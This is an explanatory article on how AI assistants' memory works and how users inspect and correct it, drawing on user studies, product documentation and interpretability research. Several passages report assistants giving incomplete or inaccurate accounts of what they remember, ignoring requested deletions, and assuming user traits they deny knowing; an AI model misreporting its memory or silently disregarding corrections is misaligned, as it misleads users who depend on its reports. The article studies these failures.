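Zhang, Liu and August collected human judgements of three steps: extracting facts about a user, choosing which facts matter for a request, and writing the answer. They used 550 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. The model Llama-3.3-70B listed lasting facts about each user, much like memory entries. Three paid annotators read the conversations and marked each fact as plausible, uncertain or unsupported. They judged 1,983 facts about 47 real users and 30 simulated ones.

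According to the paper, "an additional 22%" of the facts from real conversations were problematic. This seems to mean that the share of problematic facts was 22 percentage points higher than for simulated users. Benchmarks with simulated users may therefore make extraction look more reliable than it is.

The annotators flagged 1,225 facts as uncertain or unsupported, and GPT-5.4 sorted these by the likely reason. Overgeneralisation, where the model that recorded the facts turned a single event into a lasting trait, accounted for 53.9%. In 20.3%, the conversation didn't contain the evidence. In 16.1%, the model mistook details of a task for facts about the user, such as recording that a user had five years of marketing experience because this appeared in a fictional cover letter.

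The annotators were reading strangers' chats, so they could judge only whether a conversation supported a fact, not whether the fact was true. For example, someone who asked for one French translation may really be learning French, and a user who wrote "I'm allergic to nuts" may have been drafting a message for a friend.

They also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa for these judgements was 0.314, where 0 means people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree.

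Zhang, Liu and August trained a small classifier on the annotators' labels to catch unsupported facts. It caught 93% of them, although about four in ten of the facts it flagged were acceptable. The extraction model then revised the flagged facts, which raised the share that people accepted from 58% to above 90% in a small test on 250 facts. This figure doesn't measure how useful the revised facts were. Changing "is learning French" to "once asked for a French translation" would satisfy an annotator, but the new entry would rarely be useful.

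### Which facts should affect an answer

For the second step, the researchers paired facts about the real users with 41 requests from another dataset. The annotators and five models decided whether each fact should affect the answer in any way. Each annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. Only 37% of the facts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked were also marked by a majority of the annotators, and the share was lower for the other four models.

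When a user asked about the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory, a small model, Qwen3-4B, selected the fact that the user was creative as relevant to the answer. After training on the annotators' choices, it left that fact out. The training raised the share of its selections that people agreed with from 27% to 61%, but the model then missed a third of the facts that people considered relevant, compared with 6% before.

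People disagreed about relevance too, with an average kappa of 0.426. The formula shows what this means in practice:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two annotators each mark 20% of facts at random, they will agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them. At that rate, a kappa of 0.426 implies that they actually agreed on 0.68 + 0.426 × 0.32 ≈ 82%, mostly on facts that neither marked. When one annotator marked a fact as relevant, the other would have agreed only about 54% of the time. So without the user's own view, it is often unclear whether an answer is over-personalised.

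For the third step, five models wrote answers using only the facts that most annotators had marked as relevant. The annotators compared each answer with a generic one and judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better. Errors in extraction or retrieval could not have caused these results, because people had approved the facts.

Agreement was low here as well (kappa 0.310), and the annotators were again guessing what somebody else would like. But the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, who judged answers based on their own memories, were no more enthusiastic.

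The models scored answers more generously than the human annotators did. Several of the open models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions made almost no difference to the annotators' scores.

### Judging facts about oneself

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) asked 21 computer science researchers to check what a model had inferred about them. Their system, MyScholarQA, reads papers a researcher chooses and writes a profile of that person's knowledge, style and opinions. It then suggests ways to tailor a report and writes it. Each statement in the profile cited passages from the papers, and participants could edit any statement or switch it off.

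The participants were satisfied with 73% of what they judged. The most common fault in the profiles was terminology that didn't fit the person's field. The second most common was claims that applied to only some of the person's work, the same overgeneralisation that Zhang, Liu and August found in chats.

Automatic checks had missed these problems. In a test with simulated users, 97% of the profile statements were consistent with the papers they cited. Balepur and colleagues then gave four models the material the participants had seen, with definitions and examples of each kind of error, and asked them to predict which outputs people had disliked. None did significantly better than always guessing the more common answer. A person may say that an entry misdescribes them even when it has a source.

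Users can also be wrong about themselves. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), people compared a model's ratings of their personality with their own, and saw examples of their behaviour. In 99 of 411 comparisons, they settled on a rating between the two. One participant decided they were more talkative than they had thought. People are probably more reliable about facts such as an allergy than about traits such as "prefers direct feedback", so a user's rejection of a memory entry is stronger evidence of an error when the entry records a fact.

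Whether a memory is welcome can depend on the moment. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight people about what AI companions and other chatbots had remembered. One participant was happily singing karaoke when an AI companion asked if they were okay, because they had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another asked for an iced drink and got a reminder to avoid cold things. A developer could not have known from the stored entries alone that either response was a mistake.

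### Earlier tools for inspecting a user model

The idea that people should be able to check such records dates back to at least the 1990s, when the computer scientist Judy Kay began developing scrutable user models, which let people see what a system had recorded about them, find out why, and correct it.

*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposed that a model summarise a person's tastes in a short text and that a recommender system work from that text. Anyone who corrected the summary would then change what the recommender used. Correcting an assistant's memory summary has less effect if the assistant also draws on information that the summary omits. The paper also warned that people would check their summaries only if doing so was easy and soon led to visible improvements.

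*Memory Sandbox* (2023) applied the same principle to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It divided the conversation into pieces that users could edit, hide, delete or merge into a summary, so they could control what the model received. *Semantic Commit* (2025) examined how to add new information to an existing memory without creating conflicts. Its user study examined which features people preferred, how much control they felt they had, and whether reviewing changes added to their workload.

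All these tools help people read and correct a record. It doesn't follow that they help people find the cause of a bad answer, or that people will use them.

### What people want to see

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly young students, using ChatGPT's memory as the main example. Participants complained that assistants remembered things incorrectly or brought them up in the wrong context. One had asked about combustion, and the subject later appeared in unrelated course material.

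Participants wanted explanations as well as a list of entries. One noticed that ChatGPT announced when it had updated a memory but not which memories it had used. Others wanted to know why it had used a particular memory, which old entry a new one had replaced, or whether the system had inferred something they had never said. ChatGPT's sources lists now partly show which memories it used.

In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) heard similar requests from 12 software developers who used coding agents. All 12 wanted to view and edit the memory the agent was actually using, and to see afterwards which memories had shaped the result and which the agent had violated. Eleven said they couldn't tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a given memory.

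Some people would rather stop an assistant from saving certain information than review it afterwards. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 cases from 146 people who had wanted an assistant to forget something. Some cases involved emotionally vulnerable moments, and memories of these may be accurate and even useful to the assistant. The researchers built a tool that automatically keeps chosen subjects out of memory. In a 15-person comparison, participants said the tool gave them a clearer idea of what the system would remember than checking entries afterwards did.

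Guo and colleagues also found that one participant wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while others mainly wanted to inspect, correct and delete what it kept.

These studies show what interested users ask for, but not how common those requests are. The samples were small or, in the survey by Xu and colleagues, limited to people who had already wanted something forgotten.

### How often people look

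People who want to see an assistant's memory don't always check it often. One of the 18 people interviewed in China had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Of the 12 developers, 11 rarely inspected individual entries. One developer opened the memory list during the interview and found more than a thousand lines. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) detected no explicit request behind 96% of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, so users may also not know that an entry exists.

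Ten of the developers said they usually checked memory only when something had gone wrong. For diagnosis, these checks matter more than routine use. A memory page that people ignore for months could still help them when they get a bad answer, if it shows what the system had stored when it gave that answer.

None of these studies measured how many ordinary users open a memory page. The best counts come from an experiment in which Zhang, Li and colleagues had 132 people build two web applications with a coding agent, over four sessions. Each person had one of three kinds of memory:

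- automatic memory, with a readable summary that people could change only by asking the agent;
- a shared text file, which people could read and edit;
- MemoSync, which proposed changes for approval, listed the memories selected for each task, cited them during the work, and checked afterwards whether the agent had followed them.

| | Automatic memory | Shared file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks per person | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |
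| Changes and approvals per person | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 | 25.3 |
| Error in judging how far the agent applied a memory | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Task score | 47.7% | 51.1% | 59.8% |

With the first two kinds, people checked memory about twice per session and hardly ever changed it. People using MemoSync checked and changed it much more often, yet they reported no greater workload, and the study detected no difference in the time they took.

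Much of the extra activity came from the interface, because MemoSync asked for approval before it stored anything and each approval counted as an action. The figures show that people will review memory when the system asks them to make a specific decision, but not that they would do so unprompted. When nine developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week, some wanted fewer requests for confirmation, especially after simple instructions.

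The higher task scores are also hard to attribute to human oversight. MemoSync extracted and selected memories differently from the other two systems, and its advantage was already present in the first session. Separating these effects would require a version that made the same selections without showing them.

### Whether corrections take effect

A correction can help with diagnosis only if the system carries it out. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant does so by having simulated users ask it to change or forget a fact. They counted a request only if the assistant could demonstrably recall the fact beforehand.

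The best of five memory systems carried out 6 of 164 requested changes (3.66%). MilaMem, the researchers' own system, carried out 47% of requested deletions, Letta carried out 19%, and the other three carried out none. Some of the systems can only take in information, and the way the researchers connected them may have left out features of the original products. The results apply to requests made in conversation. When users edit an entry directly on a memory page, the system doesn't have to work out what they want changed.

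These failures affect the correction test described earlier. If a user corrects an entry by telling the assistant, a second wrong answer may mean only that the old entry is still there, so the user should first check that the entry has changed.

*PAIR* (2026) studied a conversational agent that interprets users' emotions. Six participants said the agent had taken their feedback into account. Nine described corrections that did not persist, or eventually stopped correcting the agent.

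User satisfaction is poor evidence that memory controls work. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues, 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't behave as expected, they often blamed themselves. A user whose memory correction has no effect might similarly conclude that she worded it badly.

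Participants in the *PAIR* study rated how much the agent had learned over time at 5.37 out of 7 on average, but its errors in judging how positive or negative they felt did not fall significantly. Making memory visible may itself improve people's opinion of a system. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated a chatbot higher when they could see its memory and lower when it had a memory they couldn't see.

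None of these studies shows that correcting entries on a memory page improves the answers the assistant later gives that person. A convincing test would compare answers after real corrections with answers after control edits, and have the users judge them without knowing which was which.

### Whether people find the right cause

The *MemoSync* experiment, in the third row of the table above, provides the closest evidence. After each session, participants rated how far the agent had applied each memory, from 1 to 5, and a model then rated the same thing by inspecting the finished code. With MemoSync, the two ratings differed by 0.19 points on average. The difference was twice as large with the shared file and more than twice as large with automatic memory. All three groups could inspect some form of the stored memory, but only MemoSync showed which items the agent had selected and whether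 it had followed them. That information helps separate retrieval faults from generation faults, which a memory page alone can't do.

The improvement is weak evidence about difficult failures, however. The agent applied most memories successfully with all three systems, so participants were usually judging cases in which nothing had gone wrong. Nobody asked them to explain a particular error. The study also measured how accurately people understood what the agent remembered, but its questionnaire listed only items that were in the store, so the correct response was always the highest rating. The measure therefore didn't test whether people could recognise that something was missing.

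Two incidents from the week-long trial come closer to real diagnosis. One developer left the agent working and learned on returning, from MemoSync's check, that the agent had not followed a memory. Another stopped the agent as soon as they saw it cite an incorrect memory. In both cases, the record showed a specific problem that the developer said would have been hard to notice before.

People can also misunderstand an assistant's memory and misdiagnose its errors. In interviews by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, some participants thought that memory lasted only for one chat, and others thought that it became part of the model's training. One participant described an assistant that kept changing code to meet an old requirement until they started over. The participant called this a memory problem, but the requirement may have remained in the current conversation, where editing a stored entry would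 not have removed it.

An incomplete display can mislead people in another way. MyScholarQA highlighted the parts of a report that it had tailored to the user. When it highlighted nothing for a requested change, some participants assumed it had not made the change, although the highlighting could have failed. A user could make the same mistake with an incomplete sources list.

Asking the assistant what it remembers is unreliable. Seven of the 12 developers had asked their agent to do this. Goel and colleagues tested such reports from five systems for completeness, accuracy and provenance, and the systems scored between 66% and 84%.

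Showing people better evidence may also change their attitudes more than their actions. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked claims in a model's answers about research papers to the supporting evidence. People trusted the model less with this interface, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on its answers. The task did not involve memory, and learning a new interface may have left participants less time to edit.

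An experiment on whether visible memory helps people diagnose errors would need failures with known causes. Researchers could insert one fault at a time into an assistant that uses participants' own information, then ask them which step had failed. One group could see only the current entries, and another could also see earlier versions, the retrieved items and the final prompt. If the faults were evenly divided among the five steps, guessing would be right 20% of the time. Some of the assistant's errors should be unrelated to memory, because people who have just opened a memory page may be too ready to blame what they find there.

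## What memory pages in ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and coding agents show and omit

People who use a commercial assistant have to rely on the pages and lists that the product provides, because they can't plant test errors in it or open a full trace. These pages and lists differ between companies and have changed several times since 2024.

### ChatGPT's move from saved notes to a summary

ChatGPT's first memory feature was a list of short notes. OpenAI began a limited test in February 2024 and launched the feature that April. Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, explained that the model wrote each note with a tool called "bio", and that the note then appeared in the prompt of later conversations. Users could read the notes in the settings and delete any of them.

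According to Khemani's talk *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System* (2026), which is based on a year of reverse-engineering these products, the whole list went into every conversation. This made some errors easy to diagnose. If the list contained "is vegetarian", the prompt did too, so a steak recipe could not be blamed on a failed search for that note. The list's main weakness was outdated notes. Khemani's list still said he was going to Bengaluru when he was in San Francisco.

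In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well. A background process reviewed them and wrote a profile of the user. Khemani's had 16 sections and almost 4,000 tokens. The settings page still showed only the saved notes, so Khemani had to coax ChatGPT into reproducing the profile. From then on, a user whose saved notes were all correct could get a wrong answer because of a profile that no page displayed.

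OpenAI made more of ChatGPT's memory visible in two changes in 2026. In May, it added the sources list, which shows "some of the context" behind an answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* that the memory summary followed on 4 June, when OpenAI upgraded the background process. Until then, OpenAI had not considered the process good enough to work without the saved notes.

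OpenAI warns that both displays may be incomplete. Khemani points out that the page shows a model's summary of the profile, which is itself a model's summary of the conversations. An error may therefore exist only on the page, for example if it shows "vegetarian" where the profile contains "vegetarian until August".

Some users can switch back to the saved notes. On some plans, these notes have a version history, which could show whether an update overwrote a correct entry. But the saved notes are a separate memory system, so users who switch to them after a bad answer may not learn what the newer system did.

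### What donated memories reveal about the saved notes

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examined what ChatGPT's saved-notes system had recorded about its users. Eighty regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, obtained their chat records under EU data protection law and donated them to the study. The records of 65 users contained memory entries, 2,050 in total.

The donated files included each call to the "bio" tool, which the memory page doesn't show, so the researchers could trace every entry to the message that triggered it. Users who download their own data may be able to trace a saved note in the same way. This probably won't work for the newer summary, because a background process writes it outside any particular chat.

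The study's 96% figure for entries saved without an explicit request may be too high, because the researchers searched for set phrases such as "remember" and "note that" and could have missed requests worded differently.

GPT-4o then judged how well each entry followed from the user's full history:

| Support for the entry | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Stated directly or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
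| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported | 4% |

One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which the judge rated as weakly supported. Some low-rated entries may have come from uploaded files that the judge didn't see.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* also reports that 84% of entries were "directly grounded" in what users had written. That figure seems to be the average share of an entry's words that appeared anywhere in the user's history. This is a looser test, because a long history will contain most common words whether or not it supports the entry. When the paper compared entries only with the message that triggered them, the figure fell to 47%.

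Even so, the saved notes look more reliable than the facts that Zhang, Liu and August had a model extract from public ChatGPT conversations. One likely reason is that ChatGPT saved notes after only about 9% of messages, even in conversations where it saved something. A system that saves less should make fewer unsupported claims but may miss more. The study did not measure what was missing, whether the entries were still true, or whether they affected any answers.

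About half the entries described something psychological, most often a desire or goal, which is harder for a user to check than a plain fact.

### Three ways to remove a fact

ChatGPT users who find an unwanted fact can suppress it, delete the entry, or delete the chat it came from. OpenAI describes different effects for each:

| Action | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Choose "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the fact less often | The chat, file or email that contains it |
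| Delete a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that entry | Mentions of the fact in past chats |
| Delete the chat | ChatGPT loses that source | Any saved memory made from the chat |

To remove a saved fact completely, a user has to delete the entry and the original chat, then check the summary, other chats, files and connected apps. If a deleted fact comes back, the system may have deleted it and then extracted it again from a remaining source.

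Suppression is the least useful of these actions for diagnosis. Suppose the woman who eats fish chooses "Don't mention this again" after getting a salmon recipe for her brother. If the next recipe is lamb, the setting may have helped, but she still doesn't know which step went wrong. Her diet could also still influence an answer that doesn't mention it, since OpenAI promises only fewer references.

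### Where a diagnosis with ChatGPT's controls stalls

The woman also complained that the assistant recommended vegetable pasta at the seafood restaurant. This fitted what she had said about her diet in March, but not her August message about eating fish. Suppose the assistant was ChatGPT with the newer memory system.

She should open the sources list first because it is specific to that answer, whereas the summary may have changed since. The list includes the March chat, so the old fact probably contributed to the answer. It doesn't include the August chat, but it may be incomplete.

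She then searches her chat history and finds the August message in which she told ChatGPT about the fish. The memory summary includes "cooks mostly vegetarian food and eats fish", so the system now has the new fact in some form.

Next, she repeats the question in temporary chats, which can use existing memories but never create or update any. She asks in five separate chats with personalisation on and gets pasta in four. She then asks in five more with the "Unpersonalized" option, which she must select before each chat begins, and gets a fish dish every time. If personalisation made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur slightly less than once in 20 such experiments.

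The unpersonalised option also turns off custom instructions and plugins. Anyone who uses either should remove it from both sets of chats before blaming memory.

She now knows that she supplied the fact, that the system has it, and that something in her personal context leads to the wrong answer, but she doesn't know what went wrong. ChatGPT may have retrieved the March chat without the August one, or retrieved both and put them in the prompt without dates. Or the prompt may have been clear and the model may have used the older fact anyway. To tell which happened, she would need the full set of retrieved items and the final prompt, and ChatGPT shows her neither.

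Memory can also affect the answer indirectly, by changing what the assistant searches for. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use dietary preferences to refine a web search for restaurants. If the old fact turned her question into a search for vegetarian dishes, the results may have left out the fish on the menu.

A post on OpenAI's community forum, *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, describes a similar problem. The user chiemi_baba reported that ChatGPT could sometimes retrieve memories saved in February 2026 but not ones from July 2025, and asked whether retrieval depended on when a memory was created, updated or last used. Another member pointed to OpenAI's help page, which mentioned recency and how often a person discusses a topic, but found no public description of the exact ranking. The pattern suggests a retrieval fault, but users cannot confirm it.

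The woman can still try to fix the problem by correcting the summary, marking the March chat as not relevant, or deleting that chat. She should make one change at a time and allow for a delay, because OpenAI says updates can take time to spread. She should delete the chat only as a last step, since that also destroys evidence. As with any correction test, a better answer afterwards would not prove which explanation was right.

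### Gemini's summary and change history

Google began rolling out a Memory summary for Gemini on 10 November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that sorts details into categories such as work, relationships and interests. Users can edit the text directly and view a history of changes.

The history could help most with diagnosis. If it includes Gemini's own revisions as well as the user's edits, the woman could see whether a later update removed "eats fish". But *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* (Davies, 2026) calls the page itself a "snapshot view" of what Gemini remembers, so a missing fact is as hard to interpret as it is in ChatGPT.

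Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, explains that Gemini's summary also draws on connected apps, so the model hasn't necessarily invented an entry that a user can't trace to a chat. An entry's wording may also differ from the original chat. In a conversation in Afrikaans, Ellis mentioned having two cats, and the fact appeared in the summary in English.

Ellis then told Gemini to remove the cats. Afterwards Gemini could no longer answer how many cats Ellis had, but its memory included a change to the summary involving cats. Deleting a fact to see how Gemini answers without it therefore doesn't test a memory that never contained the fact.

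Google has separate controls for things users explicitly ask Gemini to keep. *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a list that users can edit item by item. Its examples include a fact, "Remember that I don't own a car", and a standing instruction, "Always give me vegetarian recipes". In October, Oberoi (2026) found an unfinished page for saved text and images, described in *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember*. Someone investigating a wrong answer may have to check more than one of these places.

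The Memory summary is officially limited to adults in the United States who pay for a Google AI plan and use English, but Keverenge and Ellis both found it working in a browser on free accounts outside the country.

### Claude's topic files and visible searches

Claude's memory changed in the opposite direction from ChatGPT's, which went from a list to a summary. When Khemani first studied Claude in August 2025, it had no stored profile and searched old chats when needed. Anthropic then added a profile of about 1,000 tokens that users could read and that refreshed every 24 hours. Short topic files have since replaced the profile, and Anthropic says that the Topics page lists everything Claude remembers.

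Since this list is meant to be complete, a fact missing from it was probably lost in extraction or updating. Claude may still find the fact by searching past chats, which is a feature of the paid plans.

These searches appear in the conversation as tool calls, so the user can see when Claude looks something up. Willison welcomed this as an answer to his complaint about the hidden parts of ChatGPT's memory. The tool calls can also help explain why Claude missed a relevant chat, which a list of sources may not do. If Claude recommends the pasta without searching, the user knows it never looked for the August chat. If it searches for "restaurant preferences" and finds nothing about fish, the search may be at fault. Claude's help page doesn't describe a similar display for topic files, so a user may not be able to tell which of them affected an answer.

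A fact can also be missing from Topics by design. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, and turning on the setting that allows this doesn't add anything from earlier chats. If the woman told Claude about her husband's shellfish allergy while the setting was off, its absence from Topics would not be an extraction error. Projects have separate memories, so a fact saved in one may be intact but unavailable in an ordinary chat.

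The change of memory system could have lost some facts. Anthropic told users that they could export their old Claude memory until 9 September 2026 and paste back anything that seemed to be missing from the new one. Deleting a chat used to remove its contribution to the summary, but topic entries now remain, so a user can still see an entry after deleting the conversation that would have explained it.

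Users can keep a history of Claude's memory by exporting it from time to time. Anthropic says the settings show the memory exactly as Claude sees it. Comparing two dated exports would show what changed but not why, and would miss any entry that was added and removed between them.

### Coding agents' plain-text files

Some agents, including the coding agent Claude Code, keep memory in plain-text Markdown files. A developer can open such a file in any text editor and read it in full.

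Plain text is also easy to compare. Many developers already use Git, a program that stores successive versions of files and shows which lines have changed. Suppose an agent connects an online shop to the wrong version of a payment service. The history of its memory file contains this change:

```
- Use version 2 of the payment service.
+ Use the payment service.
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign the new one. An update kept the general instruction but lost the important detail. Git also records when each version was saved and under whose name, so the developer can look for the session that caused the change. This works only if the developer or agent saves versions regularly.

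The file doesn't show what happened after the update. If the agent loads the whole file at the start of every session, its text should be in the prompt, as with ChatGPT's first list. If the agent selects from many files or truncates long ones, the developer also needs a log of what it loaded. Even if the agent loaded the instruction, it may not have followed it.

Even when users can read memory files, there can be too many to check. *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts an Anthropic report on two models playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. One kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine files and won four badges. The difference in badges may be due more to the models' playing ability than to the number of files, but few people would check 413 files to find one bad instruction.

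The products' records compare as follows:

| Product | Memory a user can read | Record of changes | Record of use in an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, newer memory | High-level summary | None described | Sources list, possibly incomplete |
| ChatGPT, saved notes | Each note | Version history on some plans | Sources list, possibly incomplete |
| Gemini | Summary by category | History of changes | None described in the launch coverage |
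| Claude | Each topic file | Exports that the user saves | Chat searches and citations |
| Agents with text files | Each file | Complete for saved versions in Git | Depends on the agent's logs |

### A forgotten rule and an unwanted sign

Illingworth's article is mainly about an instruction that an AI tool kept following after it had become too restrictive. In 2025, Illingworth told the tool, which collected research, to return only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful material on AI and education later began to appear as preprints and company reports, which the tool still left out. Colleagues kept emailing papers that it should have found. Months passed before Illingworth read the memory file and saw the rule near the top.

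All five steps had worked. The tool had stored the instruction correctly and followed it, but the instruction no longer matched what its author wanted. Reading the memory was enough to find the cause, but the results contained no visible mistake to prompt anyone to look. Running the same search again without the memory file would have helped, because the missing preprints would have appeared in the results.

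*I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) describes an obvious mistake whose cause was unclear. Willison gave ChatGPT a photo of a dog and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. The resulting picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being there. It removed the sign at his request.

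Willison then prompted ChatGPT to print its hidden profile. The output named Half Moon Bay as his home and described his fondness for pelicans. Both facts were right, so this was probably over-personalisation, with no false entry to correct. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model generated both ChatGPT's explanation and the printed profile. The photo and the request for a pelican could also have suggested a coastal town. Repeating the request several times with memory off would have tested that possibility.

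He noticed the same influence in his own experiment. He had asked ChatGPT to work out where a photo was taken, then realised that the earlier chats available to it showed he was in Half Moon Bay, so he had to start the test again.

ChatGPT's sources list might now name a chat about Half Moon Bay, and its summary might mention the town. Willison had neither the list nor the summary in 2025. He could turn off the use of past chats entirely or archive individual conversations to keep them out of later answers. Three months after his post, OpenAI added a feature he had asked for, which limits memory to a single project.

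### Exact notes or a fresher summary

Willison preferred the original list because he could read every note and delete the unhelpful ones. The studies of users suggest that few people would keep up with this work, so a list that relies on its owner to delete expired notes will gradually fill with them.

Automatic revision reduces this problem. OpenAI gives the example of a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore, which the newer system changes to the past tense after the trip. In OpenAI's own tests, this system was better than its predecessors at recalling facts and at answering questions whose answers change over time.

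Revision can also introduce errors that are harder to explain than an outdated note. Khemani found that his ChatGPT profile listed trips to Thailand and Turkey during overlapping periods of 2025. He had discussed both as possible destinations, but he went to Thailand and has never been to Turkey. He and his partner made the decision in person, so his chats had no record of it. His email contained the Thai bookings, but connecting it to ChatGPT did not correct the profile.

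He could see at once that the Turkish trip was false and the Bengaluru note was out of date. He could explain the Bengaluru error from the note alone, but to explain the Turkish trip he had to recall two conversations and work out how the system had turned a possibility into a fact. A user with hundreds of chats might never find those conversations.

The exact list is better for diagnosis because it shows the words the system stored and leaves less doubt about what is missing. Most people want fewer wrong answers and rarely investigate the ones they get, so the more up-to-date summary is probably better for everyday use.

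A system could offer much of both by keeping each statement's earlier wording, dates and source chats when it revises its memory. Gemini already has a change history, and Khemani reports that it attaches creation and update times to its memories. If a user asked the system to forget something, it would also have to delete the old versions, or the fact would remain in the history.

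## Influences on an answer that readable memory does not record

A complete list of entries, even with every earlier version and source chat attached, would show only what the system had stored in readable memory. The model also draws conclusions about the user from the current conversation, and some systems hold personal information in a form that nobody can read. Much of the evidence comes from interpretability research, which studies the numbers a model computes as it works.

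### Traits inferred from the current conversation

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. A model may give the rate for the euro because it has inferred from the conversation that the user is French, even though no memory entry records this.

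Researchers look for such inferences in the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as they process text. Their usual tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a score for each possible trait:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* a list of learned weights and *b* a constant. The trait with the highest score is the probe's reading. Researchers can also push *h* in the direction of a trait, which they call steering, and see whether the answer changes.

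TalkTuner, a research prototype from 2024, used probes to give people a dashboard of what a chatbot had apparently inferred about them, with controls for changing it. Its probes read four traits from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B with at least 94% accuracy. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences of the same conversations, with no language model involved:

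| Trait | TalkTuner's probes | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socio-economic status | 97% | 96% |

Models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given trait, so the trait was visible in the text by design. Llama may still have had an internal picture of its user, but the comparison shows that these accuracy figures can't establish that it did.

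Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, controlled the wording more tightly. They trained probes on short introductions in which the user either stated a trait or revealed nothing, then applied them to conversations in which the user gave no personal details but mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a particular group. When the topics were stereotypically Asian, the share of conversations in which the probe classified the user as Asian rose from 7.4% to 98.8% for Gemma 2 9B and from zero to 24.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

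When asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of cases. But when the user asked for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. An answer could therefore assume a user's ethnicity even if the memory page didn't mention it and the assistant denied knowing it.

Stating the trait didn't always prevent the wrong inference. When users gave their gender and then discussed interests associated with another, the probe for Llama indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. Steering the model towards the stated gender worked well, but when users had stated nothing, steering it towards "no information" made its answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group even more often.

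Probes trained on explicit statements may also misread ordinary chats. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on statements like those they were trained on, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on what models inferred from natural conversations. The paper's method asks the model multiple-choice questions about the user after a real conversation. It then learns to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers that make a second copy of the model, which hasn't seen the conversation, give the same answers.

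Changing those numbers switched Llama 3.1 8B's answer about a chosen trait in 78% of tests, compared with 21% for steering the original activations and 13% for a random change. The intervention was not very precise, since it also switched answers about other traits 37% of the time. In open-ended tests, it could change a story's protagonist or a film recommendation without any change to the prompt.

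Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured the effect on recommendations more systematically. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user dropped hints associated with a race, gender or age group, and then asked for five films. Where the hints had a strong effect, pairs with a larger difference in activations also had a larger difference in recommendations, with a correlation of up to 0.87. To test whether the internal difference caused the change, they removed it:

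*h*′ = *h* − α(*v* · *h*)*v*,

where *v* is the average direction of the difference, scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 removes that direction completely, and higher values overshoot. At α = 5, the method moved Qwen3-8B's recommendations away from the stereotype 2.5 to 9.2 times as far as an instruction to ignore demographics did. On Mistral 7B, the instruction sometimes moved them the wrong way, so a user who types "ignore my background" can't assume that it will work.

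However, the hints were also topics, so someone who mentions a Kwanzaa celebration might get related films because of the subject, without the model inferring anything about race. Removing one group's direction also tended to be imprecise. It significantly reduced the targeted content in only 7 of 18 tests, and content linked to the user's other trait stayed the same in only 3 of those 7.

Users may not be able to tell how a memory entry affects an answer, even when they can read the entry. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude a memory file containing little more than a person's name, occupation and email address. For famous people, Claude's training had supplied more information. Claude's behaviour changed only slightly on average for well-known AI researchers, but some individuals had larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training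 of Claude's character, Claude's stated confidence in predicting its own actions fell by 5 percentage points. Invented people with the same employers as the famous researchers produced smaller changes in the same direction.

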